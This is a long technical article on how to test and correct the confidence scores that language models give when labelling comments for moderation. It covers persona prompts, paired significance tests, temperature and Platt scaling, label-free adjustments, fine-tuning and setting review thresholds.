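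Miao and Ungar come closer to a test in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). They collected a model's internal activations under 11 wordings that asked for different levels of confidence, and computed the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. They then raised or lowered the model's confidence score by adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model wrote it, a technique called activation steering. On MMLU questions, steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 48.5% to as low as 18.9% and as high as 88.3%.

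The researchers also looked for a direction in the activations that predicted how often the model answered a question correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction was almost at right angles to the one for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so pushing the activations along the confidence direction barely moves them along the accuracy direction. A persona that pushed them the same way would change how sure the model sounded without drawing on the information about accuracy in its activations. The researchers did not test a persona, so this last step is a conjecture.

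Stated confidence and accuracy can still rise and fall together from question to question, even when their directions are at right angles. The main steering tests asked only for a confidence score, so there were no answers to change. When Miao and Ungar asked for an answer and a score in the same reply, stronger steering of confidence made the answers less accurate. A persona may therefore be more likely to affect the labels if the model must give the label and the score together.

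#### Separate computation of the answer and the score

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence category. They altered the activations one token at a time to see which tokens' activations affected the stated confidence.

Altering the line break just after the answer changed the model's stated confidence, but altering the token just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word, had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The second question's stated confidence fell, although its text and answer stayed the same. Copying activations between two high-confidence questions caused no such drop,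 so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model.

Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, for the reasoning model Magistral Small.

The two computations are only partly separate. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped the line break from using information from the answer's tokens, about 20% of the stated scores changed, against about 10% in a control. The stated scores also predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities. They interpret stated confidence as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which the model makes before it processes the request for a score.

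This suggests a test that the study did not include: comparing a persona placed at the start of the prompt with one placed after the answer. A persona at the start can affect the answer, the evaluation and the final wording of the score. A persona after the answer can affect only the later steps, because the model has already computed the activations at the line break. If both placements lower confidence by the same amount, the persona probably changes how the model reports its evaluation, not the evaluation itself.

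In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give an example of how lower confidence scores can look better while containing less information. They found a small set of components that raise stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. They weakened these components after the model had answered, so the answers could not change. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on questions about little-known facts.

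| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Moderate steering | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Replacing the components' output with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Replacing the output gave the lowest ECE but a higher Brier score than moderate steering. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so the higher Brier score suggests that the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The ECE and Brier score after replacement are close to the 0 and 0.16 that a model would get if it were right on 20% of questions and always reported 0.20. The first row also fits an accuracy of about 20%. Replacing the output may therefore have removed most of the overconfidence by making the confidence scores nearly identical.

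#### Willingness to commit

A cautious prompt might also lower confidence by making the model less likely to commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's confidence score predicts its later decisions better than it predicts whether its answers are right.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, then received the same questions with a fifth option to decline to answer. Stated confidence from the first round helped predict which questions each model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. Yet stated confidence was worse than token confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong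 ones. Steering Gemma's activations towards low confidence also made it decline more often.

These experiments show a link between confidence and declining to answer, but they did not test personas. If a persona works the same way, the lower confidence scores would show that the model is more inclined to decline to answer, not that it has become better at finding its own mistakes.

#### More than one kind of annotator

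A prompt might also lower token confidence by making several annotators' views plausible at once. Suppose a comment uses a slur that one community finds hateful and another uses jokingly. After the plain prompt, the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95. A new prompt mentions that readers come from many backgrounds. If the model now gives 70% weight to readers who would say "hateful" with probability 0.95, and 30% to readers who would say it with probability 0.25, the result is

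0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.74.

The predicted label is still "hateful", but confidence has dropped by 0.21. If the reference is the share of annotators who chose each label, this drop could be an improvement, even though scoring against the majority label wouldn't count it as one.

This explanation is a conjecture, but a site could test it. If it is right, confidence should fall mainly on comments that divide people and stay high on those where everyone agrees. An equal fall on both would suggest a general shift instead. The earlier experiment on emotion labels gives some reason for doubt, because models' replies were only slightly more varied where annotators disagreed more. The explanation also fits prompts that mention many kinds of readers better than prompts that assign a persona for one kind, since a single persona should narrow the range of views.

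#### Extra text before the answer

A persona also makes the prompt longer and changes what comes before the label. The study that held answers fixed while changing the surrounding text found that such changes can greatly alter token confidence, although the effect was usually much smaller for lettered options. Part of any change in confidence under a persona may therefore be unrelated to the character it describes. Experiments that add irrelevant or neutral text roughly indicate how large that part is.

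### Praise, prompt styles and patient descriptions

Zhang and colleagues added remarks to prompts in the 30-model study, which allows such a comparison. One critical remark was that the model's earlier responses were totally wrong, and one irrelevant remark was about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remark | Average stated confidence, out of 10 | Correlation with token confidence |
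|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |

Criticism raised the models' confidence by about as much as the irrelevant remarks did. If the models were simply responding to tone, criticism should have lowered it. The irrelevant remarks produced about 60% of the increase that praise did, so much of the effect may come from adding text, with praise contributing a little more. Zhang and colleagues do not report accuracy for these prompts, so the experiment does not show whether the remarks also changed the answers.

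Another test removed the request for a confidence score. With one of the two prompts for base models, average token confidence was 0.569 with the request and 0.617 without it. Accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 0.405 in both cases. Asking for a score therefore lowered token confidence without adding correct answers. It also made calibration slightly worse, raising expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.122 to 0.140. Instruction-tuned models showed no significant change.

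#### Different ways of asking the same question

The form of a question can affect how readily a model uses each label. In the 2024 study of indirectly expressed hate, Zhang and colleagues tried five prompt styles: a yes-or-no question, a choice between two letters, a missing word to fill in, a label with an explanation, and a label with the targeted group. With most of these, Llama-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b called too many harmless posts hateful on two of the three datasets, but the size of the bias varied. On the hardest dataset, Mixtral's recall (the share of hateful posts it caught) exceeded its precision (the share of its "hateful" labels that were right) by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the style.

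That pattern resembles a shift in the margins, although the researchers did not test whether the shift was the same for every post. No style was clearly best for classification or calibration. The models are old, but a much larger study of newer ones reached a similar conclusion.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open instruction-tuned models whether one thing directly causes another, such as whether an infection directly causes a positive test. They compared the answers with six published causal diagrams. The five prompt styles gave only the variables' names, added definitions, asked for brief reasoning, added worked examples, or combined examples with reasoning.

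The models answered "yes" too often under every prompt style. Examples and reasoning often raised recall of the true causal links without a comparable gain in precision. Asking for reasoning lowered the ECE of Gemma-4-E4B's stated confidence on three of the six diagrams but did not consistently improve its AUROC. The confidence scores moved closer to the model's overall accuracy but did not become consistently better at identifying its errors, much as in the second row of the ten-label table.

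Agreement among the five prompt styles was more informative than the stated confidence scores. For the five larger models, using the share of styles that gave the majority answer as the confidence score produced an average AUROC of 0.772, while stated confidence averaged 0.448, which is worse than chance. With only six diagrams, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result needs testing elsewhere. It suggests that a site might learn more by checking which labels change between prompts than by choosing the prompt that produces the lowest confidence scores.

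Kumar and colleagues did not test several wordings of each style, and they sampled the replies at a temperature of 1. Some of the differences between styles may therefore come from the particular wording or from chance.

#### One sentence about the patient

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added a sentence to 2,364 medical exam questions that gave the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. They chose questions where this information was not meant to affect the answer. Each of nine models answered every question ten times, and the researchers computed confidence from how much the ten answers varied.

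The table compares two of the added sentences, "The patient identifies as heterosexual" and "The patient identifies as homosexual", for five of the models. Changes are in percentage points, with AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100. The first figure in each pair is for "heterosexual" and the second for "homosexual".

| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in AUROC |
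|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 / −7.2 | −2.0 / −5.5 | −1.7 / −3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 / −2.9 | −1.0 / −2.6 | −0.4 / −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.8% | −1.5 / −3.4 | −0.5 / −2.7 | +0.4 / +1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 / −3.1 | +0.1 / −0.1 | −2.5 / −0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 / −1.4 | −0.8 / −1.3 | +3.7 / +0.3 |

The "heterosexual" sentence controls for the effect of adding text of the same form. It lowered OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy by 2.7 points, so adding a sentence could alone account for more than a third of the 7.2-point drop with "homosexual". The rest must come from the difference in content. Llama-3.1-70B became less confident as it became less accurate, but its confidence scores also became worse at ranking the answers. GPT-4.1-mini lost about 3 points of accuracy with almost no change in confidence, so its average confidence did not reflect the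 extra errors.

GPT-5.1 appears to be an exception. Its AUROC rose by 0.3 to 3.7 points under all eight patient descriptions tested, although accuracy and average confidence fell slightly each time. Unlike the subtraction in the ten-label example, the added sentence seems to have helped rank right answers above wrong ones.

Chance could also explain the eight increases in GPT-5.1's AUROC, because all eight comparisons used the same set of replies to the original questions. If the model's ranking happened to be poor in that set, every added sentence would appear to improve it. The model got only about one question in nine wrong, which leaves roughly 250 errors for estimating the AUROC, so a chance difference of a point or two would not be surprising. The 3.7-point rise was statistically significant, but rerunning the original questions would be a better check than counting the eight increases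 as separate evidence.

Testoni and Calixto also varied the wording. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" reduced OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy loss only from 7.2 to 6.4 points. Mentioning that the patient "identifies as homosexual" in the opening description, instead of in a separate sentence, reduced the loss to 3.5 points. Accuracy still fell with both changes, but the size of the loss depended heavily on how the prompt presented the information.

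### A paired test for a real gain

To test whether a persona helps, a site should run the old and new prompts on the same comments, with the same model and the same method of obtaining confidence. It also needs a reference label for each comment. Using the same comments removes differences in difficulty and shows which labels changed.

It should then count the changes in each direction. Let c be the number of wrong labels that became right, and e the number of right labels that became wrong. The change in accuracy is (c − e) / N, where N is the number of comments. McNemar's test, which Testoni and Calixto used for accuracy, checks whether c and e differ by more than chance would explain:

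test value = (c − e)² / (c + e).

If the new prompt has no real effect on accuracy, a value above 3.84 occurs only about 5% of the time. In the invented persona example, persona B corrected 50 labels and spoiled 50, which gives a value of 0. Persona C corrected 70 and spoiled 30, which gives 16, strong evidence of a gain. If the site had tested only 100 comments and found 7 corrections and 3 new errors, the value would be 1.6. So few changes require an exact version of the test, but the evidence is still too weak to show a gain.

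The site should compare both the ECE and the AUROC of the confidence scores between the two prompts. If the ECE improves but the AUROC does not, the new prompt has probably just moved the scores up or down. The AUROC can also change because different labels are now wrong, so it helps to compute it again on only the comments whose label stayed the same.

A constant shift in the margins can improve both accuracy and AUROC, as the earlier example showed. To test whether the new prompt does more than this, the site can use half of the labelled comments to choose the best decision threshold for the old prompt and to correct both prompts' scores by the same method, such as temperature scaling. It then compares the two prompts on the other half. If the new prompt is no better, the site can get the benefit by adjusting the old scores and has no reason to adopt the persona.

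The site should also test several rewordings of each prompt, and add a neutral passage of similar length to the old prompt as a control. Suppose the persona raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, but rewording the old prompt moves accuracy up or down by as much as 3 points. The gain could then be due to wording. The result is more convincing if most versions of the persona beat both the neutral passage and most versions of the old prompt. At a temperature above 0, the site should run every prompt more than once, including the old one, to avoid the problem with the GPT-5.1 comparison.

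Every difference in AUROC, ECE or Brier score needs a confidence interval, which the site can get by resampling the comments many times and comparing both prompts on each resample. With 1,000 comments, 200 errors and an AUROC near 0.75, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. The standard error of a paired difference is often smaller, because the same comments tend to be hard under both prompts, but a gain of 0.01 would still be hard to establish.

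Trying many personas makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. If a site tests 20 personas that have no effect, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a significance test at the 5% level. The site should choose a persona on one set of comments, then repeat the whole comparison on a fresh set before using that persona.

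## Correcting miscalibrated confidence

A site with an overconfident model can correct its scores afterwards without changing the prompt. The most dependable corrections need comments with reference labels, and a few hundred may be enough. Several adjustments need no reference labels, but researchers designed some of them to improve the model's choice of label, not its confidence. Training a model takes more resources, but it can improve the ranking of the labels as well as the level of the scores.

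Any correction based on labels depends on which label is used as the reference. In the earlier example of comments that split ten annotators 6 to 4, fitting to the majority label would raise a confidence of 0.6 to 1.0, while fitting to the label of one randomly drawn annotator for each comment would leave it at 0.6.

### Rescaling the scores with labelled comments

Temperature scaling divides all the model's raw scores by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With two labels and a logit margin m,

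confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|m| / T)).

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes it towards 1. The site doesn't need the raw scores to apply a temperature T. Mattei and Loureiro show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that raising each label's probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives exactly the same result as dividing the raw scores by T.

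To fit T, the site tries different values on its labelled comments and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. The loss for each comment is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the earlier ten-label example, four of the five labels at 0.9 were right, and two of the five at 0.6 were right. If these are token confidences in a two-label task, the absolute margins are 2.20 and 0.41.

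| T | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | Average loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.649 | 0.15 |
| 1.81 (best fit) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.612 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.624 | 0.13 |

The AUROC is 0.708 in every row because, with two labels, a single temperature divides all the margins by the same number and so cannot change their ranking.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two comments has the higher confidence. Suppose a model gives one comment probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.47 and 0.52, so the second comment now has the higher confidence. The order reverses because the first comment has two other labels with substantial probability, while the second has only one. The chosen labels stay the same.

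The ten-label example also shows a limit of temperature scaling. The labels scored 0.6 were right only 40% of the time, but when there are only two possible labels, temperature scaling cannot lower the confidence in the predicted label below 0.5.

Platt scaling adds a second number, which removes this limit:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b))).

Here x is the log-odds of the original confidence, which for two labels is the size of the margin. In the example, a = 1 and b = −0.81 turn 0.9 into 0.80 and 0.6 into 0.40, matching the accuracy of both groups. Two parameters can always fit two groups exactly, so this fit is no evidence that the correction would work on new comments. Platt scaling also keeps the ranking as long as a is positive. Guo and colleagues describe a version that applies the formula to the signed margin between the two labels, where b moves the cut-off and can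 change the predicted label.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. The site sorts its labelled comments by score and replaces each score with the model's accuracy at that score. Where accuracy falls as the score rises, the site merges the neighbouring groups and uses their combined accuracy. Suppose the site has 100 labelled comments at each of the scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model classified 60, 75 and 71 of them correctly. Accuracy falls between 0.8 and 0.9, so both scores become 0.73, while 0.7 becomes 0.60. Merging creates ties, which can change the AUROC.

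Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling and isotonic regression on small networks trained to classify text:

| Task | Labels used for fitting | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 20 categories | 2,259 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| News, 8 topics | 1,097 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 872 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 1,101 | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

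Neither method helped on the eight news topics, where the network was already well calibrated.

The stated confidence of recent language models can be much more poorly calibrated. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) asked models to rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness and hatefulness. They counted a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating. They fitted each correction on 1,000 labelled texts per dataset and averaged the results over nine datasets. The table shows the results for GPT-5-nano.

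| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.376 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.161 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.162 |

The limit at 0.5 probably explains why temperature scaling did so badly. A model that always reports 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, which is close to the result here. The fitted temperatures therefore seem to have pushed most scores to about 0.5, although the ratings were right much less than half the time.

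Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling. They argue that the other corrections destroy information by compressing the scores into a narrow range around the overall accuracy, and they describe the Brier scores of Platt scaling as disproportionately high. In their own table, however, Platt scaling has the lower Brier score. The compression is a warning sign, but Platt scaling preserves the ranking of the scores. If the corrected scores barely vary, the original scores probably contained little information about which ratings were right.

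#### How many labels are enough?

There is no fixed minimum number of labelled comments for correcting a model's confidence. A correction can't set average confidence more precisely than the site can estimate the model's accuracy on its comments. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of that estimate is 0.04 with 100 labels, 0.023 with 300 and 0.013 with 1,000. A few hundred labels are therefore reasonable for temperature or Platt scaling, which fit only one or two numbers. Isotonic regression estimates a separate accuracy for each step, so it is safer with 1,000 or more. The site also needs a separate set of labelled comments to test the correction, because a correction nearly always looks good on the labels used to fit it.

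The number of errors in the sample also matters. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the model makes no mistakes on the labelled items, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fitted correction would set every confidence to 1. A model with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 comments. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction can never raise confidence.

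#### When the prompt, the model or the comments change

All these methods assume that new comments resemble the labelled ones. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a major drawback of temperature scaling for language models is that it transfers poorly between datasets, because each dataset needs its own temperature.

A new prompt can also make the old correction harmful. Suppose a site fitted T = 2, which turns a margin of 3 into a confidence of 0.82, and then adopts a prompt that halves every margin. Without correction, the new prompt would give a confidence of 0.82, but the old temperature lowers it to 0.68. A new model version can have the same effect. In both cases, the site should run the new system on its existing labelled comments and refit the correction, which requires no new labelling.

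If only the mix of classes changes, the site can adjust the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Let r be the share of hateful comments in the labelled sample and r′ the share on the site. Then

new odds of "hateful" = old odds × [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)].

If half the sample was hateful but only 10% of the site's comments are, a calibrated probability of 0.80 (odds of 4) falls to 0.31 (odds of 4 × 1/9 = 0.44), and the label changes to "not hateful". This correction works only if the hateful comments are of the same kind as before. If people have started using new slurs, the site needs newly labeled comments.

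### Adjustments that need no labels

#### Removing a preference for certain label words

A model may favour some labels regardless of the text it is classifying. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied this bias in GPT-2 and GPT-3, using prompts that contained worked examples. The models favoured labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in their training text. On one topic task with balanced classes, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

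Contextual calibration measures the label probabilities a model gives when the text to be classified is replaced with an empty input, such as "N/A". With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. A review with probabilities of 0.60 for positive and 0.40 for negative then scores 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so its label changes to negative. With two labels, this is equivalent to subtracting a constant, here 0.48, from every log-probability margin.

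Zhao and colleagues used contextual calibration to make predicted labels more accurate, and accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points. Despite the method's name, they state that this goal is distinct from matching confidence to accuracy.

Later versions estimate the bias differently. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the texts instead of "N/A". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, use real texts and subtract each label's average score over a batch, which can work with only about ten unlabelled items. They compared the methods on 13 tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2:

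| Method | Average accuracy, PaLM 2-S | Average accuracy, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration ("N/A") | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch average | 74.4% | 81.1% |

"N/A" can be a poor neutral input when the task compares two texts, because the model may treat two "N/A"s as a match. Batch averaging avoids this problem but causes another in moderation. If only 5% of comments are hateful, the average margin of "hateful" over "not hateful" should be well below zero. Subtracting it would remove an accurate base rate as if it were bias, and many harmless comments would be flagged.

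These methods are still in use. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tests several of them and, when there are two labels, describes each as a different cut-off on the same score. The evidence for these methods is about accuracy, so a site that adopts one still has to measure ECE and AUROC.

#### Averaging over several prompts

If different wordings push the margin in different directions, averaging the probabilities across prompts cancels some of the effect. Suppose three prompts give "hateful" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The average is 0.67, lower than the first two because the third prompt favors the other label. Every probability in the average must be for the same label. Averaging the probability of each prompt's top label (0.9, 0.7 and 0.6) would give 0.73 and hide some of the disagreement. Averaging does not remove overconfidence that all the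 prompts share.

Few studies directly test averaging over reworded prompts. In the earlier study of causal diagrams, agreement among five prompt styles ranked answers much better than stated confidence did, but the study used only six diagrams. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the related method of repeating a prompt, querying three open models three times per question and averaging the stated scores. Compared with using a single score, averaging lowered mean ECE only slightly in each model, at most from 0.439 to 0.417. It raised AUROC from 0.522 to 0.595 for Ministral-8B but hardly changed it for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging may therefore help with ranking, but it does little to reduce overconfidence.

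#### Asking for confidence separately from the answer

Xu and colleagues call the method behind their persona results answer-free estimation because they ask the model how many of ten questions it could answer but do not request the answers in the same prompt. They also tested the method without personas. The table gives the average ECE over nine sets of science questions, from high-school to expert level.

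| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Estimate for ten questions, with answers | Estimate for ten questions, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each subject because its summary column swaps several figures for Claude and GPT-4o. The 58.4% reduction that the paper attributes to GPT-4o is Claude's. The last two columns are the fairest comparison, since both use prompts that cover ten questions at once.

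The method's gains came from hard questions. On expert-level physics, Llama's ECE fell from 0.470 with ordinary stated confidence to 0.167, and Claude's fell from 0.556 to 0.167. On college biology, where both models were right about 90% of the time, the method made them underconfident, raising Llama's ECE from 0.014 to 0.171 and Claude's from 0.042 to 0.171. GPT-4o's ECE on college biology barely changed, from 0.040 to 0.036. A site whose model labels most comments correctly could therefore worsen its calibration by using the method.

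A site could get a score for each label by asking the model about one comment at a time, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. A score given before the label also cannot reflect a mistake in choosing that label. The earlier remedy of presenting the model's answer as the user's is closer to what a moderator needs.

#### Practice with feedback

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives models practice on a different task. The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and states its confidence each time. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a correct answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The record of this game then goes before every new question, along with an instruction to think step by step. The method needs answers to the practice questions but no labels from the new task.

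The table averages four models over general knowledge, trivia and mathematics.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning, partly because it made many more answers correct. For o3-mini, which already reasons before answering, the full method lowered ECE only from 0.101 to 0.087 and reduced AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684. A site that uses a reasoning model should therefore expect a smaller improvement, and it would have to pay for processing the game record with every comment.

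### Training a model to give better scores

#### A small classifier that learns from the model's soft labels

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5-nano's ratings and stated confidence, without human labels, to train BERT, a small language model that takes little compute to run. They turned each rating and its confidence into a soft label, a set of probabilities over about ten rating classes. If GPT-5-nano chose a class with 90% confidence, that class received 0.90 and the remaining 0.10 was split among the others. BERT learned to predict these probabilities, and its predictions then replaced the stated confidence.

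Averaged over the nine datasets, ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. Both improved on every dataset. For politeness, ECE fell from 0.365 to 0.106, but for hate speech it fell only from 0.659 to 0.468, which is still very poor. The study did not report AUROC, and lower confidence scores alone could explain much of the improvement in the Brier score.

The method can correct only some kinds of overconfidence. Suppose GPT-5-nano puts 70% of a group of similar texts in one class and 30% in another, always with 90% confidence. If BERT can't tell the texts apart, it learns a probability of about 0.63 for the first class, so its confidence reflects the inconsistency. But if GPT-5-nano puts them all in the same wrong class, BERT learns to predict that class with 90% confidence. With 1,000 human labels, Platt scaling did far better on the same model, reaching an ECE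 of 0.023.

#### A second model that predicts whether answers are right

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained BERT to predict the probability that each of several language models had answered a question correctly. BERT's input was the question and all the models' answers, so it could learn that disagreement between them is a sign of error. The study covered 12 models and four sets of open-ended questions, with about 1,000 to 2,000 training questions per set. Another language model labeled the answers as correct or incorrect.

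The table compares the models' own token confidence with BERT's scores for two of the prompt types. Selective accuracy is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, so a higher value means better ranking.

| Model and prompt | ECE, own | ECE, BERT | Selective accuracy, own | Selective accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, no examples | 0.447 | 0.056 | 0.713 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-2-27B, with examples | 0.235 | 0.088 | 0.584 | 0.713 |
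| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 0.458 | 0.040 | 0.747 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3-70B, with examples | 0.336 | 0.061 | 0.532 | 0.730 |

Both prompts greatly improved calibration, but the ranking improved only when the prompt contained worked examples. Agreement among models may not be the most important factor, since the version that did best across all the comparisons used only one model's answers, with a training loss that gives extra weight to badly misjudged examples. A site should try that version first because it avoids running several language models on every comment. The random forest that combined labels and confidence from different personality prompts is similar to the multi-model approach, with personas in place of models.

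#### Fine-tuning the model's stated confidence

ConfTuner changes the language model itself. After the model answers a question, the method reads the probability q(i) of each confidence number i from 0 to 100 and computes

loss = Σ q(i) × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its number at random from those probabilities. If the model puts 0.6 on "90" and 0.4 on "70", the loss is 0.042 after a right answer and 0.682 after a wrong one. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest, on average, when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

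The researchers trained three models on 2,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning, then tested them on new questions of that kind and on four other datasets. They also retrained the models with SaySelf, an earlier reinforcement learning method. The table shows results averaged over all five datasets.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, SaySelf | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, original | AUROC, SaySelf | AUROC, ConfTuner |
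|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.681 |

ConfTuner improved both calibration and ranking on average. SaySelf improved calibration a little in all three models but clearly improved the ranking only in Ministral. It also needed far more data than ConfTuner, with 100 sampled replies to each of 90,000 questions. The comparison comes from the ConfTuner paper, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

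None of the five datasets required sorting texts into categories. The closest was a set of yes-or-no questions, where ConfTuner's gains were smaller. Llama's ECE fell only from 0.147 to 0.139, and Ministral's AUROC hardly changed, at 0.515. A site will probably need to train on its own comments and test the result on other comments.

Users of closed models can still get better-calibrated confidence scores by using a separate model. Li and colleagues trained Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers, and Llama's scores had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own scores. AUROC improved less, from 0.595 to 0.628.

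### Choosing a remedy

For most sites, the best first step is to label comments. At 30 seconds each, one person can label 600 comments in five hours, which gives 300 for fitting a correction and 300 for testing it.

| What the site has | What to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred labels and token probabilities | Temperature scaling, or Platt scaling if some groups of labels are right less than half the time | A few hours of labelling |
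| A few hundred labels and stated confidence | Platt scaling | A few hours of labelling |
| 1,000 or more labels | Isotonic regression, compared with Platt scaling | More labelling |
| About 2,000 labels, and scores that rank poorly | A small second model, or ConfTuner if the site runs an open model | Labelling and training |
| No labels | Agreement among several prompts, used only to decide what to read first | One model call per prompt for every comment |

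Rescaling alone is worth trying only if the AUROC is clearly above 0.5. If it is near 0.5, the rescaled scores will match the average accuracy but won't help moderators find the errors. The site then needs new information about each comment, from other prompts, another model or further training.

A site without hand-labelled comments cannot check whether any remedy has worked. Answer-free estimation may give a better idea of how many of the model's labels are wrong in a difficult batch, but it could overestimate the errors in an easy one. Hand-labelling even 100 randomly chosen comments would show whether the site's batch is difficult or easy.

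## Setting review thresholds and reporting the results

A site that has tested its confidence scores still needs a rule for acting on them. The usual rule is to accept every label whose confidence reaches a threshold and send the rest to human reviewers. The threshold should depend on how much harm an error does and how much work a review takes.

### From costs to a threshold

Let C be the damage done by a wrong label, R the cost of a review, and p the probability that the label is correct. Accepting the label costs (1 − p) × C on average. If reviewers never make mistakes, a review costs R. The site should therefore accept the label when (1 − p) × C is less than R, which means

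p > 1 − R / C.

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.95, the value used in the first section. If it costs 5 times as much, the threshold is 0.80. These thresholds follow from an old result known as Chow's rule. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) works out how the rule changes with unequal error costs, fallible reviewers and limited reviewing time.

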